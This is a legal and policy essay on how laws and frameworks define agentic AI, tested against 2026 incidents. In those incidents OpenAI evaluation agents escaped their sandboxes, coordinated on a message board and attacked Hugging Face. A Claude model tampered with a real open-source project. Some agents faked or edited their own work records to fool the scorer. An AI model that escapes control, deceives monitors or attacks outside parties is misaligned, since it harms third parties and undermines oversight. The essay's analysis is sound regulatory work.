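### Other American laws

According to CAIDP, SB 1106 would have been the first US state or federal law to define agentic AI. If so, no such definition was in force in July 2026. CAIDP had an interest in making the bill sound important, but its claim fits the findings of Gluck, Do and Rice (2025), who tracked 210 state bills that could affect private companies' use of AI in *The State of State AI* and reported that few dealt directly with agents. California's SB 53, for instance, defines frontier models partly by the computing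 power used in training.

In 2025, Delaware enacted H.J.R. 7, a joint resolution on agentic AI. Gluck and colleagues describe it as the country's first regulatory sandbox for agentic AI, a scheme for trying out products under a regulator's supervision. According to CAIDP, the resolution does not define "agentic AI" in law.

Another of Cabaldon's bills would exclude AI agents from certain open-government laws. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1159* (2026) explains that words like "person" and "member of the public" in those laws would not include AI systems, "autonomous agents", robots or other nonhuman entities. The bill hardly needs to define "agents", since a program requesting public records would not be a person whether it was an agent or a workflow. Both houses passed the bill without a vote against it, and it went to the governor on 28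 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026).

### A ban based on capabilities

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing such systems and get approval before releasing them.

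*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary released before the bill, defines superintelligence in two parts. The first covers a system that shows, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes the first part of the bill's definition as covering a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", but does not mention matching it. The difference matters because a model could match people at most office work long before it exceeded them.

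The bill would also ban systems with traits that might lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. When the sponsors announced the bill, they also gave subverting shutdown commands as an example of a dangerous ability it would prohibit.

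Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one such trait, including inside a company. The coding agent in its developer's tests would therefore have the same legal status as the one in the shop. A chat assistant without tools could also fall under the ban if it gave real help with designing a weapon, though none of the California definitions of agentic AI would have covered it.

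### Would it ban today's AI?

Del Schlangen, writing in Reason, argues that the bill would outlaw current systems and punish people for what AI could do, not for harm it has done. The best evidence is the sponsors' press release, in which they wrote that today's models can hack into computers by circumventing restrictions and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of banned traits. Schlangen adds that one could dispute whether AI yet "greatly" accelerates research, but that the word "automate" has no such qualifier. The criminal penalties would also apply to people who violated the ban recklessly, without intending to.

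The argument is persuasive about the wording. The deception trait may be even broader than the research trait, because almost any capable language model can write a lie that somebody will believe. A court might read "could lead to" superintelligence as limiting the trait to unusually serious deception, but a company could not safely rely on that.

The sponsors, however, might not see this as a mistake. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites the intrusions of summer 2026, in which AI systems from several companies broke into other companies' computers, as evidence that developers are already losing control. It also notes that Anthropic in 2023, and Meta and OpenAI in 2025, said they would stop or pause development if their technology outran their safeguards, and argues that none has done enough to honour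 this. On that view, a law that missed today's most advanced models would be too weak.

Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. The planned department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so the sponsors apparently expect some existing systems to remain in use in a safer form. A ban on possessing any system with even one listed trait fits poorly with that plan, unless companies have time to remove the trait before the ban applies.

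Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a federal AI agency and is open to a temporary pause, but thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill. It had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, and it lapses if it has not passed when that Congress ends in January 2027. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly builds better AI. According to Reason, the current bill uses that term once and never defines it, so it would be a poor source for the skinny bill's central definition.

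### What an inspector would have to prove

Under SB 1106, agencies would have reported on their own systems, so nobody would have had to prove that a system was covered. If a later law attached penalties to the July definition, an inspector could show in an afternoon that the coding agent met it. The session log would show the model dividing a repair into steps, running commands and trying something else when one failed. The account settings would show that it could change live software. The inspector would not need to know how intelligent the model was or what else it might do.

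Under the federal bill, the inspector would have to show that the same agent has a capability, and might start by giving it a set of AI research tasks. Completing them unaided would be strong evidence of the first banned trait. The inspector would learn much less from a failure, because the agent might have had the wrong tools or too little time, or might not have used its full ability, as Everitt and colleagues found with most of the models they tested. A company therefore can't establish that its agent lacks a capability by showing that it failed, however many times.

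If the law includes the phrase "can easily be modified", this becomes even harder, because the inspector would have to consider systems that nobody has built yet, such as the same model with more memory, better tools or further training. How easy a change is also depends on who makes it. A developer can retrain its own model in ways that a customer who only rents access can't, and anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public. For inspectors to apply the phrase consistently, the law would have to specify whose skills count and how much money and time they may spend.

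Some of the dangerous abilities are easier to test if the law is read as banning what an agent tends to do. For example, an inspector can test whether an agent subverts shutdown commands by ordering it to stop in the middle of a job. But if the law bans the ability itself, an agent that stops every time might still be illegal, because any agent with enough control over the computer it runs on could disable the program that is supposed to shut it down. An inspector or the developer could establish this from the agent's permissions alone, and the developer could then remove those permissions.

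## A test of the definitions: the 2026 intrusions by AI agents under evaluation

The federal bill would apply even to AI that a company runs only in its own tests. In July 2026, agents in such a test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. These agents were much like the last of the six test systems, the unreleased coding agent, but they affected systems outside the company.

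### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. Each agent had to break into practice software and bring back a secret string, called a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran under fewer safeguards than the company's products do. They worked on isolated virtual computers and were supposed to have no access to the internet or contact with one another. Some got around both restrictions. From 11 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents running on an unreleased research model did most of this, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, also took part.

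The scale became clear in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of investigation at OpenAI on behalf of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 sent more than 70,000 messages and files through a message board that agents had set up on a shared internal service. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's own report gave no number, but the company confirmed METR's figure, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much material. They describe these agents as often unreliable, so the finer breakdowns are less certain than the totals.

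Many of the agents had unintentionally been given impossible tasks, because their practice software had no weakness they could use in the required way. The agents soon found a shortcut for producing correct flags, but they had read a paper about the test and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so they looked for ways to deceive it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI gives more weight to the agents' search for solutions online. Either way, the attack was pointless, since OpenAI's scorer didn't include the check and would have accepted the flags.

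Other companies had similar incidents. Google said that a Gemini model had accessed three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude was told it was in a simulation but had a live internet connection.

### Which definitions cover these agents

Nearly all of the definitions cover the agents involved in the 2026 intrusions. Each agent combined a language model with a scaffold and tools, chose its own steps and tried something else when a step failed. It therefore meets ISO/IEC's definition, all of Anthropic's, the one in OpenAI's practical guide and the one in the July text of California's SB 1106.

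The agents would probably also pass the causal test, because their behaviour depended on what they thought the scorer would accept. If they had believed that a correct flag was enough, many would presumably have submitted one and stopped. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, since nobody gave some agents a different account of the scorer and compared the results. Changing only the real scorer would not have been a fair test, because the agents' view of it came from a paper.

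The wording of a few definitions fits these agents badly. OpenAI's customer guides and Osmond and Jego's definition both include guardrails in what an agent is. OpenAI had removed some of the safeguards for this test, and Osmond and Jego's definition, read literally, would stop applying to an agent once it broke out.

CAIDP's draft for California covers only AI with several coordinated agents. OpenAI had launched these agents to work separately, so they would not have counted as agentic AI under this definition at the start of the test. They would have met it within hours, when they found the message board. A company can't plan to comply with a rule if whether the rule applies depends on what the company's agents do later.

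The June text of SB 1106 also raises a problem, because it covered only systems capable of reaching beyond their own network. NIST's definition is similarly limited to systems that can make persistent changes outside themselves. In both cases, it is unclear whether this means what a system is permitted to do or what it is able to do. OpenAI had designed the test so that the agents couldn't reach beyond their network, but they did. If the definitions refer to permissions, the agents arguably met neither when the test began. They met both if ability is what counts, though OpenAI might have learned this only from the intrusion.

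This also weakens the case for relying on permissions. An auditor listing these agents' permissions would have found a small action space consisting of an isolated computer and a service for installing software. The list would have been accurate, but the software enforcing the limits had flaws, and the agents were good at finding such flaws. For models with strong hacking skills, an auditor has to treat the sandbox as something the agent might change.

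### An attack on a real target

A separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) raises the question of which consequences a model responds to. From 25 to 28 July, AISI ran cybersecurity tests in which agents had access to the open internet and some safety filters were off, according to its *Incident Report*. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the technical paper, which reports 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 attempts. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to solve its challenge by tampering with a real open-source project and winning over the project's maintainer. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

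AISI was unsure how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. If it thought the maintainer was part of the simulation, better information might have stopped it. A researcher could test this by rerunning the scenario many times and telling the model in half of the runs that its target was a real, unrelated person.

This would be a partial version of the causal test, because it would change only whether an attack would harm a real person. If the rate of attacks stayed the same, either the model did not believe what it was told or avoiding harm to that person had little influence on its choices. That wouldn't show that the model had no goal, because it was apparently trying to solve the challenge, and an attack would be just as likely to help with that whether or not the maintainer was real.

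To test whether the model attacked in order to solve the challenge, a researcher could keep the real person in the scenario and tell the model that tampering with the project could no longer help it do so. If the attacks stopped, this would be good evidence that solving the challenge was the goal behind them. If they continued at the same rate, the researcher would have to look for another goal, or for a habit from training that no longer served any goal.

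If the model attacked targets less often when they were described as real, the reason would also be unclear. The model might be sensitive to harm, or it might suspect a test and behave better when it thinks someone is watching. Both would be forms of adaptation, but only sensitivity to harm would protect a maintainer when the model believed that nobody was checking.

### The European Union: unreleased models

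The agents at OpenAI easily meet the AI Act's definition of an AI system, so the Act's lack of a category for agents made no difference. The high-risk rules didn't cover them, because an internal test of hacking ability isn't one of the high-risk purposes and those rules don't apply until December 2027. That leaves the duties for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk.

European lawyers disagree about how far those duties reach. The Commission told Soares that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with its main training run. On this reading, the duties covered OpenAI's research model even though no customer could use it. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. Gori describes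 the Act as product legislation built around "placing on the market" and "putting into service". OpenAI had done neither with this model.

Both views may be partly right, because a duty can begin in training even if some of the penalties only make sense for a product. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run evaluations, request access to models and seek fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Withdrawal would achieve nothing for a model that was never on sale, especially as OpenAI had already locked away its weights. A demand for documents or a fine could still have an effect, so whether the duties applied at all remains important.

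The AI Office has an easier case for GPT-5.6 Sol because it was already a product. Agents running on Sol repeated one of the break-in techniques and copied some of Hugging Face's private test data into a public dataset. But a regulator that could act only on Sol's part in the intrusion would be addressing the less important of the two models.

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a provider can say it has shut down one model and is using another. Pandit thinks regulators should clarify which precautions they could require, possibly including limits on internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems. Such a requirement would apply to how a company runs its tests, so it would still be useful if the company changed models.

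In an earlier incident, in May, OpenAI's models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public service for sharing code. Soares reports that Brussels has admitted OpenAI did not submit a report that the Act required. If the Act did require a report, its reporting duty already covers at least some incidents in testing, and a better definition of an agent would not have produced the missing report. The AI Office had no enforcement powers in May, and its unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when it gained them. Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator on the Act in the European Parliament, thinks the legal powers are sufficient but the Office needs more political backing, resources and expertise.

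### California's definition of a critical safety incident

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, avoids the European dispute about release because it covers models that developers use only internally. It applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, who must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The reporting form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Like the AI Act, the law has no category for agents, but it didn't need one to apply to these intrusions.

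The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) sets out four kinds of critical safety incident. The July intrusion compares with them as follows:

| Kind of incident | The July intrusion |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury | No reported death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident | The conduct fits, since the law lists unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control, but nobody has reported harm on this scale |
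| Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no reported death or injury |
| A model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such deception | Arguable |

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that OpenAI did not have to report the intrusion, because the law covers only incidents that injure someone or cause catastrophic harm and excludes this kind of evaluation. The first reason is correct for three of the law's four categories of incident. The second is too broad, because the exclusion appears only in the fourth category and applies to evaluations designed to elicit deception against the developer. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking of practice software.

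KQED published its article in July, before Wijk and colleagues reported that the agents had extensively researched how to fake, edit and delete the records of their own work. Agents had successfully faked something, though only on a small scale, in about 7 per cent of the records the investigators evaluated. This looks like deception that could subvert monitoring, and the fourth category doesn't require an injury. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not the people supervising them, or that such small falsifications didn't show a material increase in catastrophic risk. The second reply would be harder to sustain because OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot".

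Legislators chose the injury threshold deliberately, narrowing some of the incident categories late in the bill's progress to those that actually result in harm. This was one of several changes that answered opponents' concerns. A threshold is useful because a developer that had to report every unexpected command would bury the state in trivial reports. But a loss of control that hurts nobody can be the best warning of a later one that does, and the state can learn from it only if someone reports it.

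A bill in Congress has a different gap. *The AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on the government's orders. Its reporting duty covers loss of control without requiring an injury, but only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The sponsors cited the Hugging Face intrusion as an example of the danger, yet their own reporting duty would probably not have applied to it. A court might decide that an attack on another company was no longer part of the test, but the wording invites the opposite argument. (The draft was dated 13 July, before the public knew of the intrusion.)

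Criminal law applies yet another test. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, generally punishes people who access computers intentionally, and OpenAI says that no human directed its agents to do this. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would likely violate the act.

### The state's lawsuit

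California could sue over the intrusion even if it wasn't a reportable incident. On 16 November 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a case against OpenAI in San Francisco. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws that California didn't write for AI. These are the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and a Civil Code provision on public nuisances.

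The complaint alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public with assurances about secure sandboxes and constant monitoring. In the nuisance claim, the state argues that no one who depends on an internet-connected computer should have to pay to protect themselves from a company's unsafe experiments.

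A court can decide the state's claims without deciding whether OpenAI's systems were agents. The complaint uses the word to describe what the models can power, but the wrong it alleges is the company's conduct. The claims don't require release or bodily injury either. But the state has to prove much more about OpenAI's decisions than it would under a reporting rule, which a company would violate simply by missing the deadline.

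Some of OpenAI's statements support California's position. OpenAI acknowledges that an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, and that the leaders who responded to a security incident in July did not know how significant this was. The two sides differ on how OpenAI discovered the attack. According to the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its August account, OpenAI says its own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and that it made the connection the next day and then notified Hugging Face.

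OpenAI's spokesperson said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) also quotes the company as promising to keep working with Bonta's office on safety standards. The similar incidents at Google and Anthropic support the claim that the problem is widespread, but they don't show that OpenAI took adequate precautions, and a court could hold that several companies were careless.

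According to the state's complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says that the company refused to give detailed information about all of these incidents and answered subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages. If SB 53 had required reports of every loss of control that reached another organisation's computers, the state would have been entitled to some of this information without a subpoena.

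In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve evidence and said it might have violated consumer protection and other laws, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). On 12 November, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. Their lawsuit, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), does define an agent in a footnote. It borrows OpenAI's wording for customers, under which an agent can "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf".

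The footnote's definition refers to the user's tasks, which makes it an odd description of the agents in this case. OpenAI's testers had asked them to break into practice software, and nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks to help the group. A definition like this fits an agent less well the further it departs from the user's tasks, which is when a court is most likely to be interested in the agent. The poor fit doesn't affect this lawsuit, because the companies' liability doesn't depend on the footnote.

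### One agent, or 700?

Most definitions describe a single agent. Each of the agents at OpenAI had a practice task and few permissions, so they might have seemed manageable if assessed one at a time. But together they reached milestones that, according to Wijk and colleagues, they could not have reached alone.

Some evidence supports treating the group as one agent. A single coordinator gave hundreds of assignments to other agents and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from this coordinator, directly or through others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others. A measure of goal-directedness would give such an agent a low score for its own task and a higher one for the group's project.

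But the group was not fully unified. OpenAI describes one agent that kept blocking a queue that others needed and ignored their requests to pause. The agents' goals overlapped, since all of them aimed to pass the test, but each aimed to pass its own task. Kenton and colleagues' procedure would therefore not merge them into one agent.

The group is also an impractical unit for a rule, because nobody can identify it until it has formed. About 50 agents joined the message board within hours of the first message, and more than a thousand others joined over the next few days. A company that has to assess a system before running it needs a unit it can identify in advance. The best candidate is probably everything that one operator runs on shared infrastructure. OpenAI could have known before the test that thousands of agents would use the same service to install software, even if it did not expect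 them to leave messages there.

A rule could still apply as soon as an operator ran one agent. The larger unit would matter for the duties that follow, such as assessing risks, keeping logs and being able to stop the agents. Stopping them one at a time, or closing a single channel, may not be enough. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the shared service after an outage, which happened to erase an earlier message board, but by 8 July the agents had created another.

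The unit also affects how a law counts harm. SB 53's reporting duty covers incidents that involve one or more of a developer's models, so it applies whether one agent or 700 took part. But the law's $1 billion damage threshold applies to a single incident. The coordinated attack on Hugging Face would probably count as one incident. If 700 agents had independently attacked 700 small companies, each attack might count separately, and possibly none would reach the threshold, even if the total damage were greater.

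Defining the unit by operator would not work as well for agents that belong to different companies, like the colluding pricing agents in Singapore's framework. No company could assess the whole group in advance, but a rule could require each company to keep records that an investigator could combine.

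## Where the definitions part from the formal criteria, and the enforcement gaps that follow

The table below compares the main definitions with the causal test of Kenton and colleagues, under which a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. The AI Act does not define agents, so its column shows which systems are AI systems under the Act. Singapore's framework is not in the table because it only lists features that agents usually have.

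| Test system | Causal test | OpenAI's practical guide and Anthropic's 2024 post | ISO/IEC 22989 | NIST's request | EU AI Act | California's July text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Out | Out | In | Out | Out | Out |
| Chat assistant without tools | Unclear | Out | Unclear | Out | In | Out |
| Recommender | Unclear | Out | In | Out | In | Unclear |
| Refund workflow | Out | Out | In | Unclear | In | Out |
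| Coding agent on live systems | In | In | In | In | In | In |
| Same coding agent in tests | In | In | In | In | In | In |

Five cells are unclear, for these reasons:

- **Chat assistant, causal test.** If someone tells the assistant that readers will see only the first line of each reply, it may move its answer to the top. That would be adaptation. But the assistant never sees what its replies bring about, so it can adapt only to what people tell it, and a tester would have to find out whether it does.
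- **Chat assistant, ISO/IEC 22989.** The result depends on whether writing a reply is an action.
- **Recommender, causal test.** It passes if its continuing training counts as part of the system, but a frozen recommender generally fails.
- **Recommender, California's July text.** It adjusts to results, but it probably doesn't divide its goal into tasks.
- **Refund workflow, NIST's request.** The model's only choice is a category, and NIST doesn't define "discretionary actions".

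Some of the other cells also depend on choices. The coding agent passes the causal test only if "policy" is read more loosely, to mean how the agent does its job in a given setting. The thermostat would pass if it were assessed together with its designers. A system marked "in" in the EU column may still face no requirements under the Act, because most AI systems face none.

For these six systems, neither the companies' definitions nor California's July text clearly contradicts the causal test, but they would conflict with it on other systems. For example, the chess program that the Commission leaves out of the AI Act passes the causal test, but both companies' definitions exclude it because it contains no language model. The definitions differ from the formal criteria in five recurring ways, and each could leave a gap in enforcement.

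### Parts and permissions instead of adaptation

Most definitions of an agent list things an inspector can look for, such as a model, tools and write access. Under the causal test, a system is an agent if its behaviour depends on its effects, whatever its parts. Parts are easier to check, but a company can rearrange them to fall outside a definition.

According to CSIS, vendors call basic automation an "agent" to sell it as transformational, and they market powerful tool-using systems as simple assistants to avoid scrutiny. CSIS names no vendor that has done either, so the enforcement gap is a prediction, though a reasonable one.

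Redesigning a product might get it past an inspector who checks for tools and write access, though renaming it alone shouldn't. If a rule covers only systems in which the model directs the process, as in Anthropic's 2024 distinction between workflows and agents, the company that makes the coding agent could write a fixed sequence of steps, "investigate", "repair" and "report", and let the model run any commands within each. The product would then follow the fixed steps of a workflow, but the model might still spend an hour changing live software during "repair".

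A definition that names a technology also misses agents built in other ways. NIST's definition requires a generative model, so it excludes the recommender whether or not the training counts. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, objects that definitions centred on language models overlook much of the research on agents. Bent compares two papers on "agents" from the same AI conference. One connects language models in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, while the other trains agents by reinforcement learning to play hide and seek and find treasure. NIST's definition could cover the first but probably not the second. This exclusion follows from the text, but the enforcement gap is only a prediction, because the definition appears in a request for comments, which imposes no duties.

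### Supervision as a trait of the system

Phrases such as "limited direct supervision" and "minimal human intervention" describe how much people supervise a system or intervene in what it does. If a rule covered only agents that act without human approval, a company could avoid the rule by adding an approval step and leaving its agent unchanged. For example, an employee at the shop might click once each morning to approve all the refund agent's payments from the previous night.

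IMDA warned in its January 2026 framework that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale. An exemption for supervised agents would therefore reward companies for promising oversight that those with the most agent workflows probably can't provide. Anthropic's usage study is partial evidence of this problem, since more than 40 per cent of sessions by its most experienced users ran with full automatic approval. But those users were not trying to avoid a rule, and it is still a prediction that companies would use nominal approval to get around one.

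CSIS proposes a classification that records supervision separately, listing what a system may start by itself, what needs approval, where it fits into the organisation's work and who is responsible when it acts. An assessor can update those entries when the arrangements change, without deciding again whether the product is an agent. The proposal is for defence agencies, which can refuse to buy from a vendor that won't supply the information, whereas a regulator would need a legal power to demand it.

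### Goals assumed to be the user's

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly define agents as working towards a user's goals. The formal criteria don't require the goals to be a user's. Kenton and colleagues' procedure can identify a goal from experiments, and one version of MacDermott and colleagues' score searches for the goal that best predicts the behaviour.

Agents can lose track of an assigned goal. *Technical Report* (2025) studies goal drift in language-model agents, including some that managed simulated investment portfolios. These agents had one assigned goal and were exposed to a competing one, such as maximising profits and minimising emissions. At the end of each run, the researchers asked the agent to state its goal and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to classify the answer. In the setting where the only pressure came from a switch of goals, agents whose stated goal had drifted almost always gave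 a mixture of the two, and only GPT-4o mini ever gave the competing goal by itself. These models are old, and an agent may misreport what it is pursuing. Still, a mixed goal fits poorly with a definition that refers to the user's goal, because the agent is only partly following the user's instruction.

If a law covered only systems that carry out a user's tasks, a company could argue that an agent doing something else was not acting as an "agent" at the time. OpenAI's agents behaved this way in the July 2026 intrusions, when they attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. But the intrusions aren't evidence of the legal gap, because neither lawsuit against OpenAI depends on whose goal the agents were pursuing.

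### Degrees without a measure

OpenAI's white paper treats agenticness as a matter of degree but gives no units for measuring it. The OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* doesn't supply a scale either, though it suggests that future work could distinguish systems by how autonomous and adaptive they are, among other things. If a legislature attached duties to "highly agentic" systems, companies would not know in advance whether they had to comply, and two inspectors could reasonably disagree about the same product.

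A formal measure gives agency a unit, but the cut-off still isn't obvious. Under MacDermott and colleagues' measure, a system that picks the goal-serving option nine times in ten scores 0.53 bits for each choice between two options. With a cut-off of 20 bits, it would count as an agent from its 38th choice. A company could stay below the cut-off by dividing each job into shorter ones, unless the rule counted them together. This gap is also a prediction, because the scales appear only in research and voluntary guidance.

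### No fixed boundary

NIST counts the model and its scaffold as one system, but most definitions don't specify which components are part of an agent. Suppose one firm supplies the coding agent's model, another the scaffold, and a third the connection to the payment software. Each could say its own product isn't an agent, because the model only produces text, the scaffold contains no model, and the connection does nothing until something calls it.

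Nannini and colleagues note that under EU law, the provider of the agent and the provider of the model may be different legal entities with different obligations. This division doesn't necessarily create a gap, because the firm that assembles the agent is the provider of an AI system. A gap would arise if the law covered only the agent's separate parts.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a European lawmaker, similarly warned that the AI Act's definition might not capture agents' autonomous actions, according to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (2025). The Act does refer to outputs, not actions. But a language model acts by producing output that the scaffold carries out, and the European Commission gives issuing function calls as an example of how an agent acts. The gap he warned of therefore looks small.

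New York City's law on hiring software provides the best evidence that an unclear boundary can weaken a binding rule. The law isn't about agents, but its ambiguity about what an audit must cover is documented.

### Osmond and Jego's survey

In March 2026, Osmond and Jego published what they call the first systematic comparison of how governments, international bodies and companies define agentic AI. They examined eleven frameworks and checked them against documentation from six developers: Anthropic, Google Cloud, OpenAI, Microsoft, C3.ai and Meta. They found that none of the eleven defines the technology precisely enough.

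The eleven documents differ widely in legal weight. Only the EU AI Act is a statute. Seven are guidance, principles or technical descriptions from the OECD and G7, NIST, Singapore, New Zealand, New South Wales, the UK's ICO and the European Data Protection Supervisor. Another is the StepUp StartUps consortium's European landscape report. The last two are an academic working paper on AI that obeys treaties and a Bank of Singapore press release, which announces a tool for writing reports on the source of clients' wealth and whose loose wording is poor evidence of how regulators define agents.

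Osmond and Jego's comparison was also partly out of date. They judge Singapore by a 2020 framework for AI in general, which describes a system without human oversight as having "full control", and they object that this wording draws attention to the machine instead of its permissions. But Singapore had published its framework for agents in January 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and much of it is about permissions. They also judge NIST by its January 2023 risk framework. But NIST's January 2026 request defines an agent system as a model plus software that gives it tools, which is close to what they recommend.

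They find four recurring errors:

- describing AI systems as if they had human abilities such as reasoning and judgement
- confusing agentic AI with systems made up of several agents
- treating autonomy as a matter of degree
- describing the reuse of stored text as learning or memory.

They are right about the number of agents, which makes no difference under any of the formal criteria. The other three charges are weaker.

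On human vocabulary, Osmond and Jego argue that a language model only predicts the next piece of text, so rules should govern the code and permissions around it. But a mechanical description and a human one can both be true of the same system. AlphaGo's network only does arithmetic, yet the easiest way to predict its moves is to suppose that it wants to win. Osmond and Jego's own definition also uses human vocabulary, describing agentic systems as "autonomously perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions". Their advice is better than their argument for it, since an inspector can check a system's permissions more easily than its judgement.

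However, they go too far in claiming that an agent's instructions and permissions strictly limit what it can do. They make an exception for cases where the developer failed to set up proper access controls, but that exception has turned out to be large. In 2026, agents from several companies got out of their test environments. Instructions are an even weaker limit, because a model can fail to follow them.

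They call it a fallacy to treat autonomy as a matter of degree, arguing that an agent differs from a chatbot in having a loop. But their definition also requires "minimal human intervention", which is a matter of degree.

The charge about memory is correct for the model itself. Developers usually freeze the weights, and "remembering" means that software feeds old text back to the model. Osmond and Jego conclude that a system which appears to have learned "has not changed at all", but that depends on what counts as part of the system. Suppose the coding agent discovers on Monday that the "release" command no longer publishes anything, and records this in its notes. On Tuesday it reads the notes and uses "preview" instead. The model is the same, but the product the shop relies on behaves differently because the effect of an action changed. Osmond and Jego have a point that nobody should have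 to recertify a product each time it saves a note, but a rule that ignored the notes altogether could miss an important change.

### Is there a safe harbour below level four?

Osmond and Jego describe a level-three agent as a single model that plans and carries out several steps but doesn't persist. Their most specific claim about enforcement is that regulators create a safe harbour for these agents by defining agentic AI as "Level 4 or 5 systems".

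They cite no source for this, and none of the definitions they quote sets such a level. The closest is the European Data Protection Supervisor's, which requires several coordinated agents and mentions persistent memory. If a legislature copied it into law, a single agent that started afresh on each job would indeed fall outside the law. But the definition appears in a technology report that has no legal force. The AI Act, their only binding example, sets a very low threshold for autonomy, which a level-three agent would easily meet.

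A safe harbour also has to protect companies from some duty, so a company gains nothing by staying at level three if no duty depends on being "agentic". The claim is therefore a useful warning to drafters, but not a documented gap. ISO/IEC's scale illustrates the danger better than any of the eleven frameworks, because a rule limited to systems that are "autonomous" in the scale's strict sense might cover no product on the market.

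### A loop with tools

Osmond and Jego would look for a loop in which a model acts through tools, receives the results and continues. Such a loop is neither necessary nor sufficient for agency under the causal test.

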